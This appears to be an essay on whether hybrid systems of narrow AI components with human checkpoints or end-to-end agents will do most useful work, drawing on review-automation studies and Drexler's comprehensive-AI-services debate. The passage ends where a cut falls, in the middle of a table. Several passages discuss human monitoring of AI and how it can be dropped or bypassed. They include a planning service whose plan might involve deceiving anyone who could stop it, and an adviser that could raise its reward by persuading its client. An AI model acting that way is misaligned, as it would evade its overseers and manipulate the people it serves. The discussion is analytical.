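# Hybrid systems of narrow AI components and human steps versus end-to-end AI agents

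## The two designs and the forecast in dispute

In a hybrid system, AI components do some steps of a job and people do, choose or approve others, in an order that the designer has largely fixed in advance. An end-to-end agent takes a goal, chooses its own steps and tools, and returns a finished result without human steps in between. Developers now usually build both on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted or prompted for many tasks. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text.

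Forecasters disagree about whether hybrid systems or end-to-end agents will do most of the useful work. Some expect most useful automation to come from hybrid systems, well before any agent can do whole jobs alone. Eric Drexler published an early version of this view in 2019. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from many bounded AI services, and agents are one kind of service among others. Others expect general agents to overtake hybrid systems almost as soon as anyone builds those systems. They expect the human steps to become the part that slows the work or makes it worse.

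### One literature review, three ways of doing it

Suppose a health service wants to know whether patients who have recovered from depression should stay on antidepressants to prevent a relapse. Many trials are relevant, but their results do not all agree, so a team carries out a systematic review. It searches databases for studies, screens them against written criteria, extracts data from those that pass, analyses it (often by pooling it in a meta-analysis) and writes up the answer.

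In the traditional review process, two trained researchers complete each step independently. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) use this process as their standard of comparison in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) cite an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, and a separate estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs per review. ASReview, a screening program, already uses machine learning to rank abstracts by likely relevance, but a person still screens them and decides when to stop.

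PARIS is a hybrid system. A coordinating LLM passes the work through 15 specialised LLM agents in a fixed order, from a research question to a draft manuscript. This makes it a pipeline (also called a workflow), a sequence of steps set by the designer, each with a defined input and output. An AI system that does one bounded step in a pipeline is a narrow component, whether its developer trained it only for that step or restricted a general model to it. PARIS stops at three checkpoints, where a person inspects the work so far and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. The researcher reviews borderline papers at the first, the adequacy of the collection of papers at the second, and the outline at the third.

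In one of two trial runs, changes from the second checkpoint raised the number of pre-2023 studies from 1 to 19. But Cruz and colleagues' audit of the runs also found unrecorded and delegated checkpoint decisions, so a checkpoint in the design does not guarantee that a person checked the work. They have not yet compared the output with reviews by human teams.

Two rates measure how much a checkpoint helps. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person notices and corrects or sends back. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the person changes for the worse. For example, an AI component makes 100 screening decisions and gets 10 wrong. A checker who catches 7 of those errors but spoils 2 of the 90 correct decisions has a catch rate of 70% and a wrong-override rate of about 2%, and reduces the errors from 10 to 5.

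Human checkers can be less accurate than the AI from the start. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao (2025) reported that an LLM system named otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies at the screening step, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. The two rejected ineligible studies about equally well. These are the developers' own figures, from a preprint.

An end-to-end agent would take the antidepressant question and return the finished review. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The system takes a research question in plain language and does everything from the search to the statistical report with no human step in between, although its designers seem to have fixed the order of the stages. They tested it on whether LLM-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones, a question already covered by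 a published meta-analysis. AutoSynthesis found five of the seven studies in that meta-analysis. It estimated an effect of 0.143 (Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of their spread), compared with the published figure of 0.020.

Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the gap is within the 0.20 tolerance used in earlier work on reanalysis. That seems generous. A reader of the automated report would conclude that LLMs have a small but statistically significant advantage, whereas the published report shows an effect close to zero. An estimate of −0.18 would also have been within that tolerance, even though the effect would be in the opposite direction.

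Commercial "deep research" tools, which search and summarise literature by themselves, are another candidate for the end-to-end role. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *ReviewPilot* that these tools do not record which studies they exclude or where the extracted values come from, and a review without those records is very hard to check. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence, reproduces guidance from March 2026 that accepts agentic search for getting a first sense of the literature but not for formal evidence retrieval.

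### Who picks the next step, and how often a person looks

Most real systems fall between the two designs. Where a system falls depends on who or what picks the next step and how often a person looks at the work.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company Anthropic in December 2024. They divide "agentic systems" into workflows, in which LLMs and tools run along "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and they advise developers to start with the simplest system that works.

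Their distinction does not settle the second choice. An agent in Anthropic's sense may pause at a checkpoint to ask a person for judgement, whereas an end-to-end agent by definition does not. A workflow may run from start to finish with nobody watching, as AutoSynthesis does. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) describes agents that read and synthesise studies while a user steers them in real time. A system can also fit both categories. Cruz and colleagues describe PARIS as a workflow on the large scale, because the order of steps never varies, and as a set of agents on the small scale, because each component decides how to do its own task and may write code to do it.

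Developers in 2026 still use the words in more than one way. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, keeps the earlier distinction, and Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, a programming framework's documentation, adopts it. OpenAI's *Building agents* defines an agent by its instructions, guardrails, and access to tools with which it acts for the user. That definition does not specify who chooses the order of steps, so an LLM that makes one database query inside a rigid pipeline could count as an agent. OpenAI also lets developers choose who runs the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries and the order of steps (OpenAI and others call it a harness). In *Building effective agents*, a blog post on the Anthropic guide, Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

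Labels are therefore weak evidence about what a system does. Cao's first abstract called otto-SR an "end-to-end agentic workflow", combining three terms that suggest different designs. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* calls it an "LLM-based workflow" and makes clear that two people reviewed every discrepancy when the system updated a set of published Cochrane reviews.

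### End-to-end training is a separate question

"End-to-end" has another meaning in machine learning, and debates about automation often confuse the two. End-to-end training means training one model to go all the way from input to output, instead of training separate parts and joining them. A driverless car might use one network that turns camera images directly into steering, or one model to recognise objects and another to plan the route. This choice of training method doesn't determine how much of the job the system does alone.

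For example, the data-extraction pipeline in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses one model to convert page images into text and a second to extract figures from that text. A developer could replace the pair with one model trained end to end, from page image to extracted figure. The new model would still do a single bounded step, and a person could still check its output before the analysis. Conversely, an end-to-end agent can rely on a search engine, a page reader and a language model that different companies trained separately. So evidence that one large network outperforms several joined ones does not show that people should be removed from the process.

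### Three strengths of the forecast

The forecast in favour of hybrid systems comes in three strengths, and evidence for the weakest does little for the others.

The weakest version of the forecast is that hybrid systems will deliver useful automation before general agents do. This would be true of reviews if health services came to rely on those from pipelines with checkpoints some years before they relied on those from unsupervised agents, even if the gain were modest. People who expect agents to overtake hybrid systems quickly can accept this version and add that the lead will last a few months.

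In a stronger version of the forecast, hybrid systems deliver most of the value that general agents would. In the strongest version, general agents, when they arrive, also add little to what hybrids already provide.

The second and third versions are different claims. "Most" might mean 60%, and the other 40% of a large sum is not little. Agents might also do work that nobody would otherwise pay for. When a review costs $141,000, few organisations would order one on a minor question or repeat one every week. Taherinezhad and colleagues hope that automation will allow "living" meta-analyses, which are updated as new studies appear. If unsupervised agents were the only way to make these affordable, a comparison based on the reviews people commission today would miss much of what agents add.

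### What "most of the way" measures

The stronger versions need a measure of how far a hybrid system gets, and the choice of measure can reverse the answer. In a hypothetical review that needs 1,000 hours of work, assistants paid $40 an hour spend 700 hours on screening and extraction, and senior researchers paid $100 an hour spend 300 hours on the search, analysis and write-up. An AI system then takes over screening and extraction, and the senior researchers spend 200 hours checking its output. Excluding computing costs, the results are as follows.

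| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that people carry out | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40% automated |
| Human hours per review | 1,000 | 500 | 50% saved |
| Staff cost per review | $58,000 | $50,000 | 14% saved |
| Reviews finished per 3,000 senior hours | 10 | 6 | 40% fewer |

If assistants could do the checking, the last two rows would look much better. The numbers are made up, but the spread between the rows is plausible. Published evidence mostly covers the top of the table. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues collected 222 studies of AI review tools in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*. Of these, 61.7% dealt with screening titles and abstracts, and only 4.1% reported any time or workload outcome.

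Counting steps also treats each step as either automated or not, although the quality of the work varies a great deal. On the epidemiology reviews in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis*, five LLMs had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.80 for detecting that an article contained a given kind of data, and between 0.61 and 0.67 for extracting the data correctly. F1 combines how much a system finds with how much of what it reports is right, and a perfect score is 1. Extraction could count as automated in a pipeline that used any of these models, but a person would still have to go through the records.

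Cost comparisons also need care, because a reported cost may leave out human time. Cruz and colleagues cite a system called LUMEN with a median cost of $22.65 per review, more than 99.9% below $141,000. The $141,000 covers only human time, however, and they found no report of what people did in the LUMEN process.

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a good step does not guarantee a good result. The researchers tested AI systems on 86 published meta-analyses. The best search component returned 200 articles per question, which included 91.7% of the traceable articles that the original reviewers had used. LLMs then wrote reports from those lists, but the reports named at most 51.2% of the right articles. Better searching did not help, since one of the models, GPT-5.4, still listed only 48.0% of the right articles when it was given no others.

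Xie and colleagues also tested two agents that ran repeated searches, which listed only 27% and 30% of the right articles. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because they saw fewer than 50 articles on average, against 200 for the fixed pipeline. When the researchers moved the correct articles to the top of the search results, one agent's share rose to 48.8%, level with the pipeline's. The models also date from before the summer of 2026.

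Gartlehner and colleagues have designed a study that should measure more of this directly. It compares human-only work with partly and fully automated tools in real Cochrane reviews, and records accuracy, time on task and the impact of errors. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

### The time horizon

Those who expect general agents to take over soon usually cite another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to the stated level. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take minutes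 or days.

In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon of the strongest models had doubled every few months for years, but it is now uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A whole systematic review takes far longer than this. Taherinezhad and colleagues cite estimates of more than 1,000 person-hours. But much of that time goes to short tasks repeated thousands of times, such as judging one abstract, and a model does not need a 1,000-hour horizon to do those. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, where a program can often check the answer. Deciding whether a paper meets a medical review's eligibility criteria takes judgement, so a long horizon in software may not carry over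 to it.

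## Drexler's argument that services come before general agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected the many bounded services of CAIS to offer everything people wanted from an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent before anyone had built one. He argued against a picture of advanced AI that was common among safety researchers at the time, in which developers eventually build AGI as a single agent that pursues long-term goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

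The report grew out of documents Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, and was published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and how to keep it safe. Drexler did not predict how long people and AI components would share ordinary work such as systematic reviews. The nearer-term forecast about hybrid systems is based partly on his model, but it needs assumptions he did not make.

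### How general capability could grow without a general agent

Drexler's argument starts from how people improve AI, which is through research and development. This work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler points out that none of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research. Better tools then help produce even better ones, which speeds up progress. This feedback occurs across the whole research process, so no single system has to modify itself.

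Some of this was already happening when Drexler wrote. In 2017 researchers used machine learning to find better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Drexler expected such work to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought automating the routine parts would still speed up progress a great deal.

Drexler then argues that people want AI to perform tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single task needs every skill, but people keep wanting new things done, so the range of tasks that AI can do has to grow. An AGI agent would extend that range by learning. In Drexler's model, developing a new service is itself a service, which involves working out what the client wants, designing, building, testing and releasing a system, and improving it in response to feedback. Each of these is a bounded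 job that AI systems can do, with people in some of the roles. A collection of services that can also make new services can therefore extend to any task, even if no single service can do them all.

This is why Drexler calls the services "comprehensive". In his 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, *Reframing superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

Drexler expects services to come first because of the order in which abilities would appear. A system that could turn itself into a superintelligent agent would have to be very good at AI development before it became good at anything more dangerous. Its developers, who would already have experience with weaker versions, could immediately use that skill to build and improve particular services. They would have little reason to confine it to an autonomous agent first. Advanced AI development might therefore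 produce an AGI agent, but it does not need one to make progress.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn on the job, but developers can train an AI system, freeze it, test it and give every user the same version. An agent that keeps rewriting itself may no longer match the version that developers tested.

Drexler concludes that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". An AGI agent would have to perform the same functions as a collection of services, and would also have to fit all of them into one autonomous system. In his view, the agent seems simpler only because nobody has to describe what goes on inside it.

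This is a good argument that general agents are unnecessary, but a weaker argument that people won't want them. Drexler defines the services as covering every useful task, along with a smooth interface to all of them, so an agent could not do any useful task that the services can't. But it could do the same tasks faster, more cheaply, or with fewer of the mistakes that happen when one service hands work to another. Drexler denies that dividing up the work makes it less efficient. He relies mostly on the record of software engineering, where developers have long built large systems from smaller parts with defined functions, but he also expects specialised systems to cost less to run for a given task.

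### Translation and engineering design

Drexler uses machine translation as an example of a service that could be superintelligent and still be safe. The system takes in text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. A better translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these, but that knowledge would not widen its task. As Drexler notes, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and this would remain true however intelligent the system became. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, any computation used for other plans is waste, and optimisation will tend to remove it.

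The translation example shows that a component can know a great deal and still do one narrow step. But translation is an unusually easy case, because most requests have a clear beginning and end, and the client can state the task by supplying the text. It is also an example of a bounded service rather than a hybrid system, since nobody checks the output unless the user chooses to.

His second example, engineering design, is closer to real professional work. The client may not know exactly what they want, the system has to plan, and the result affects the physical world. These features lead people to expect an agent. Drexler divides the work as follows (the footbridge is an added illustration).

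| Part of the system | What it does | For a footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turns the client's words, sketches and gestures into an informal concept | "Light, cheap, and wide enough for wheelchairs" |
| Specification | Turns the concept into formal requirements, and explains them to the client | A minimum width, a maximum load and a budget |
| Design search | Proposes designs, simulates them and scores them, again and again | Thousands of candidate structures |
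| Shared library | Stores useful designs for later projects | A deck section from an earlier bridge |
| Screening and use | Compares the finished designs, and collects experience from those that people build | Two proposals, then data on wear |

A separate development process builds and upgrades all of these parts.

People are involved mainly at the start and end of the design process. A client explains what a bridge is for, corrects the specification and chooses among the proposals, while the search in between may cover thousands of designs without anyone reviewing them. Drexler describes this oversight as a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. He adds that oversight can still fail badly, since a design that gives people what they think they want may turn out to be harmful.

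Human engineers organise design work in roughly the same way, and Drexler argues that an AGI agent with engineering skills would have to do all these things too. That seems right as a description of the work, but one model could do the tasks in several rows of the table, and Drexler himself says the degree of integration is "a matter of convenience". The example does support the claim that a complex design task has natural places for a person to step in, even when software does almost all the work between them.

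### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Involving people in AI development may slow it down, and competition would then push developers to leave them out. Drexler responds by distinguishing three forms of involvement.

- **Participation** means acting inside the development loop, for example by approving each experiment before the next can start. This can cause delays.
- **Guidance** means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by testing new components in applications and directing resources to the most promising.
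- **Monitoring** means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that someone can intervene if there is a safety problem.

People can guide and monitor automated research from outside the research loop, so their oversight doesn't have to slow it down. They can also take part in the loop where they have something to contribute, but they don't have to. Drexler concludes that even very fast, fully automated research could leave safety-critical roles to people.

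Drexler makes this claim only for basic research, such as improving algorithms and training methods, whose results need not affect the outside world directly. By contrast, he expects many applications to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement, and this part of his argument does not cover how fast that development can go.

This limits how useful the distinction is for hybrid systems. PARIS, the review pipeline described earlier, stops at each checkpoint until a researcher responds. Drexler would call this participation, the one form of human involvement that he agrees can cause delay. A designer could replace the checkpoints with monitoring, in which a researcher watches the review as it runs and interrupts when something looks wrong. The review would finish sooner, but any error the researcher missed would go straight into the next step. Drexler says that guidance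 and monitoring need not slow research down, but he leaves open which kinds of misbehaviour monitors would need to look for and what they should do about them, so his argument doesn't settle whether monitoring would catch enough errors.

### Asking people less often

For applications, where people have to be more closely involved, Drexler looks for ways to use less of their time. One is to give the AI system a model of what people approve and disapprove of, trained on sources such as news, fiction, law and philosophy. The model will often be wrong about whether people would approve of an action, but Drexler expects it to be more reliable about whether they would care. If the system predicts that people would care and is unsure whether they would approve, it asks them; otherwise it continues without asking.

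Drexler also suggests sharing each answer among many copies of the system. His example is self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central developer and receive upgraded software in return. With *N* cars on the road, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/*N*. The same scaling applies to human advice.

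Suppose that driving software needs a person's advice the first time it meets each of 5,000 kinds of situation, and that each piece of advice takes 10 minutes. One car learning alone would need more than 800 hours of human help, which few owners would accept. If a million cars share the answers, each car needs about 3 seconds of help on average. Similarly, if developers fix the cause of a new error as soon as one car in a fleet of *N* meets it, only that car ever suffers the error, so the chance for any particular car is at most 1/*N*.

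These savings depend on the copies doing similar work and on answers from one case applying to others. An answer about how to pass a stopped school bus is useful to every car in the fleet, but a decision about whether a borderline trial belongs in a review of antidepressants may not help with a review of knee surgery. The savings also depend on someone noticing the error and fixing it without causing a new one.

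Where the conditions do hold, human time per task keeps falling as the system spreads. Drexler expects people's roles in AI development to shift from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance. People therefore keep a role in his model, but it also gives a reason to expect many checkpoints in routine work to disappear.

### Why leaders might keep the big decisions

Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions for longer than tactical ones. He accepts that competition will push them to hand tactical decisions to AI, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading in fast financial markets, because a person is too slow. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and mistakes have worse consequences. If an AI system can make an excellent strategic decision, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

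Drexler uses American nuclear strategy as an example of how slow decisions can allow fast action. Planners have revised the strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate response to an attack. Leaders could likewise approve a plan in advance and let AI systems carry it out quickly. In an emergency, he says, a leader could scan a list of good options and make a "quick, gut choice". He thinks senior decision makers will want to keep their authority, since the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions.

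This could explain why a person stays in charge, but it gives no reason to think that the person improves the result. Someone who picks quickly from a better-informed system's list may add very little. The argument also depends on rivals leaving enough time to choose. If one side automates slightly more of its decisions and gains from it, the other side has a reason to do the same.

There is also a risk that the system steers the choice. Drexler has a neat answer to part of this problem. Suppose developers reward an adviser for the results that its advice brings about, and advice that the client rejects achieves nothing. The expected result is then

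*probability that the client accepts* × *value if the client accepts*

and the adviser can raise its score by being more persuasive as well as by giving better advice. If developers reward it only for the second term, the value of the outcome given that the client accepts, persuasion gains it nothing. It can set out the costs, benefits and risks of several options and leave the choice alone. Drexler warns that the market may still favour the wrong kind of adviser, because companies that compete for users have an incentive to make advice appealing.

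### What Drexler concedes

Drexler counts "stable, task-oriented" agents as services, and he expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services working together could start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build.

Drexler also accepts that good AI services would make an AGI agent easier to build. So many people want to build one that he thinks someone probably will, unless others actively prevent it. But he claims this would happen in a world that already had very capable services, some of which could help with security.

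Given these concessions, an end-to-end agent that takes a research question, returns a finished review and then stops would count as a service in CAIS, because it has a bounded task and a client and doesn't rewrite itself. A world in which such agents did most office work, with no human steps, could fit Drexler's model. His claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value compares one self-modifying agent with a complete range of AI services, many of them fully automatic. It is therefore little evidence about whether a pipeline with people in it can match an end-to-end agent at the same job.

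The report therefore gives some support to the weakest version of the hybrid forecast, in which useful automation arrives before general agents. The stronger versions also require that the human steps remain worth their cost.

### The objections of 2019

Many of Drexler's critics agreed with him about the order of events. After several months of conversations with Drexler, Ngo wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI appeared, though he had doubts about what would happen next. He suggested, for example, that AI might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as people do.

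Ngo questioned whether complex work divides up neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, that changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another service that wrote the essay. He accepted that AI systems could have parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how the parts connect, because he expected systems that learned their own internal structure to perform better.

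Something also has to combine the services. Ngo argued that a system able to do this for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods, which would make it a lot like a general agent. He guessed that Drexler would build this system out of bounded services too. In that case, Ngo said, they disagree about whether a system divided this way could compete with a single general agent.

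Ngo also expected companies to remove people to become more efficient. If one AI system gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep one. The services might then merge into a single system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

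Rohin Shah, then an AI doctoral student who had written his own summary of the report, was less worried about this. He compared the executive's position to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always followed after checking that they didn't lead to a closed road. The check takes little time, so a company that keeps it wouldn't have to fall far behind. Ngo replied that in such a company the AI would be doing the chief executive's job, and the person would be more like a board of directors. They could both be right, because the company would still have a human step, though a much smaller one than "hybrid" suggests.

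Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on AI safety, challenged Drexler's assumption that advanced services will exist for some time before any AGI agent appears. Drexler's safety plan needs that time so that people can use the services to prepare their defences. Dai asked why someone would not simply connect a few services into an agent as soon as they existed, or use them to design one.

Shah answered with an example in which one service spends an hour producing a plan and a second carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Together they can do long and complicated tasks, although each has a bounded job and neither pursues a long-term goal. Dai objected that if someone asks the first service for a plan to cure cancer, the plan may include deceiving anyone who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but a developer in a hurry might drop the human-readable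 version and send the plan straight to the second service.

Shah conceded the point about plans. He still thought the danger was easier to deal with in a plan that people could inspect, but he agreed that Drexler's arguments for a long gap were not strong enough to convince everyone. The exchange also suggests that a hybrid stage could be short. If the only difference between the hybrid and the agent is that a person reads the plan, a developer can remove that step in an afternoon. Whether they do will depend on what the step costs, how often it prevents a serious mistake, and who is liable if they remove it.

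Shah's main disagreement with Drexler was about performance. He expected a single general system to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once developers could build it. In areas such as image recognition and language processing, one model trained end to end had eventually beaten designs with separate parts. He still expected services to come first, because systems built from separate parts tend to be ready sooner and need less computing power.

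Drexler replied that a wide range of tasks has no single "end to end" to train on, because tasks such as witty conversation and safe driving have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He also thought that most fields have few direct links with each other, so a system gains little from merging its knowledge of organic synthesis and ancient Greek. Where close links do help, developers can train services together. Shah responded that joining services more closely makes it harder for people to see what each one knows and does. The boundaries between components are also where a designer can most easily put a checkpoint, so merging components to improve performance may leave fewer places to check the work.

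About two years later, Shah restated his view. He argued that with enough data, computing power and model capacity, an end-to-end system beats a structured one on the kind of cases it was trained for, and that harder tasks need more of all three. At any given time, people therefore use structured systems for the most complex tasks that AI can manage. End-to-end systems later replace them on those tasks, and people use structured systems for harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached about human level, or a little beyond.

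Shah was writing about how developers build AI, and his structured systems may have no people in them. But if the same pattern holds for hybrid systems, the hybrid stage may end at different times for different tasks. Hybrid systems as a group could then last much longer than any one of them. A company that spends two years building a pipeline for one task could still find that an agent does the task better by the time the pipeline is ready.

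In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) considered how large the units of AI might be. He began with the prediction by Marx, Engels and others that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. He had argued before that one AI project was unlikely to get far ahead of all the others, because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. Hanson read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, that AI is safer if the work comes in many small pieces, often from separate firms, than if one system has to do it all.

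The size of the pieces is an empirical question and probably varies between kinds of work. Screening abstracts is easy to hand to a separate supplier, because the criteria and the abstract contain most of what the supplier needs. Ngo's essay is at the other extreme, because the writer needed much that he had come to understand along the way. Drexler's model fits best where the pieces are small. The case for hybrid systems is also strongest there, because a person can check a small piece without redoing the whole job.

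### How Drexler revised the argument

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He still thought its general model fitted the facts quite well, although large language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single general technology could provide many different ones. He pointed out that developers still adapted these models to particular tasks through further training or prompts.

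Drexler accepted that language models, which put a wide range of abilities into one system, significantly weakened his claim that a general agent must be more complex than a collection of services, though he did not think they settled the matter. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them.

Drexler did not change his mind about the value of powerful single agents. He knew of no persuasive argument that they would be worth more than equally capable arrangements of task-focused systems, which he had begun to call "open agencies". One reply was that an agent could be worth a great deal to an owner who wants it to earn money with little or no supervision. A collection of services may be as productive, but it is less attractive to that owner if it repeatedly needs them to make decisions.

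## Specialised components or one general model

A designer can use a system trained specifically for each step of a pipeline, or use the same general model for every step with different instructions. In a systematic review, for example, ASReview learns from a reviewer's decisions how to rank abstracts, and does little else. An LLM can screen the same abstracts using written criteria, then extract the data and draft the report.

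Hybrid systems are likely to last longer if each step needs its own specialised component. Such pipelines take time and money to build, but an end-to-end agent can't easily replace them. A general model that can do every step makes pipelines much easier to build, but it may soon be able to do the whole job without a pipeline.

### Drexler's case for focused components

Drexler argued in 2019 that developers should build broad abilities by combining focused ones. They would train each component in depth on one kind of subtask and then use it in many applications. His example is a child chasing a ball into the street. Driving software that learns only from roads may handle this badly because it rarely happens there, but children often chase balls on playgrounds. A component that had learned how people behave in many settings could help the car. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might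 do better to use a strong mathematical system than to discover the mathematics itself.

Part of Drexler's reasoning was that transfer learning, in which practice on one task improves a model's performance on another, worked poorly at the time. Researchers had trouble with it even across similar games, so he saw little reason to train one model on radically different tasks. He also valued separate components because developers can identify, intensively train and test them. A single network trained end to end may have no part that corresponds to "predicting what pedestrians will do".

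However, the playground example supports breadth as well as focus. A component that models how people behave everywhere has a narrow job in the car but needs very broad training. Foundation models get such training, and they transfer what they learn much better than the systems Drexler wrote about.

### Why one model became the base of most services

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that Drexler's report had missed the importance of foundation models. He took the report, perhaps contrary to Drexler's intent, to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and slowly moving on to the rest. Barnett thought this was reasonable when training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018, but very wasteful if a model needs something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately.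 Developers instead train one general model and adapt it to each task with a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning.

He illustrated the difference with made-up costs. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies work through them gradually. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating a great deal. Hanson had expected progress to arrive in many small pieces instead.

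Barnett added that generality comes in degrees, so the change might be more gradual than these numbers suggest. He guessed that training computation would have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion to get from models that can automate a few valuable tasks to models that can automate almost everything people do.

He also expected only a few companies to be able to afford the best general models. Most services would then be built on a handful of base models and could inherit their faults. When one AI component in a pipeline checks another, the two may therefore make the same mistake if they share a base model.

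Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a general model costs more to run than a specialised one. A company that wants only translation can fine-tune a general model and then compress it, whereas a model doing a chief executive's job might need all its breadth. He also pointed out that people still divide up their work even though a human assistant can be highly general. One general model can therefore serve as many narrow components, each with its own instructions and limits. Barnett called his argument an update to CAIS rather than a refutation, which seems fair, because it removes the need to train a specialised model for each step but doesn't settle whether the steps should be separate.

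### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), makes a broader argument against designing the parts by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same pattern recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method that uses much more computation eventually does better. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving with more computation.

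In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton noted that the same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He thought researchers kept making the mistake of relying on hand-built knowledge because it helps during a typical research project, while the growth in computation takes slightly longer to matter.

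A designer who fixes the steps of a pipeline also builds in an idea of how the work should be done. If Sutton's pattern applies, the fixed steps will help today's models but hold back later ones.

But the lesson is about how developers build systems, and it doesn't show that each system should do everything. The chess program that beat Kasparov could do little besides play chess. A small model that learns to read heart scans from a very large collection of them would also be a specialist, and it would fit Sutton's advice. His argument counts most against hand-written rules and a rigid order of steps.

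In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made a different objection. He thought splitting a capable system into services would either leave out what makes intelligence powerful, making the services too weak to matter, or leave one service with so much general intelligence that it would be as hard to control as an AGI agent. Soares was replying to an imagined version of Drexler, and he warned that he might have misrepresented Drexler's actual views.

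His standard for "matter" was very high, since he was asking whether people with narrow AI services could prevent a catastrophe before someone built a dangerous general system. A service can fail that test and still save a hospital a lot of work. Drexler had never required services to have limited intelligence, as his example of a superintelligent translator shows. But Soares's second possibility describes how many systems now work, because an LLM that divides up a task and directs the other components needs most of the generality. Whatever makes a general agent hard to trust may then be present in that one component.

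### One large model or a hundred smaller ones

Drexler returned to specialisation in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). He now expected large general models to direct smaller specialised ones, so that generality itself would become a speciality. His main new argument was about the cost of training.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training cost grows roughly in proportion to parameters × tokens. If developers also increase the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, then

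*training cost* ∝ *parameters* × *parameters* = *parameters*²

A model with 500 billion parameters costs about 100 times as much to train as one with 50 billion. For the same money, a developer could train 100 of the smaller models, or 10,000 models with 5 billion parameters each. The table shows how much text each option would need, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

| | One 500-billion model | 100 models of 50 billion | 10,000 models of 5 billion |
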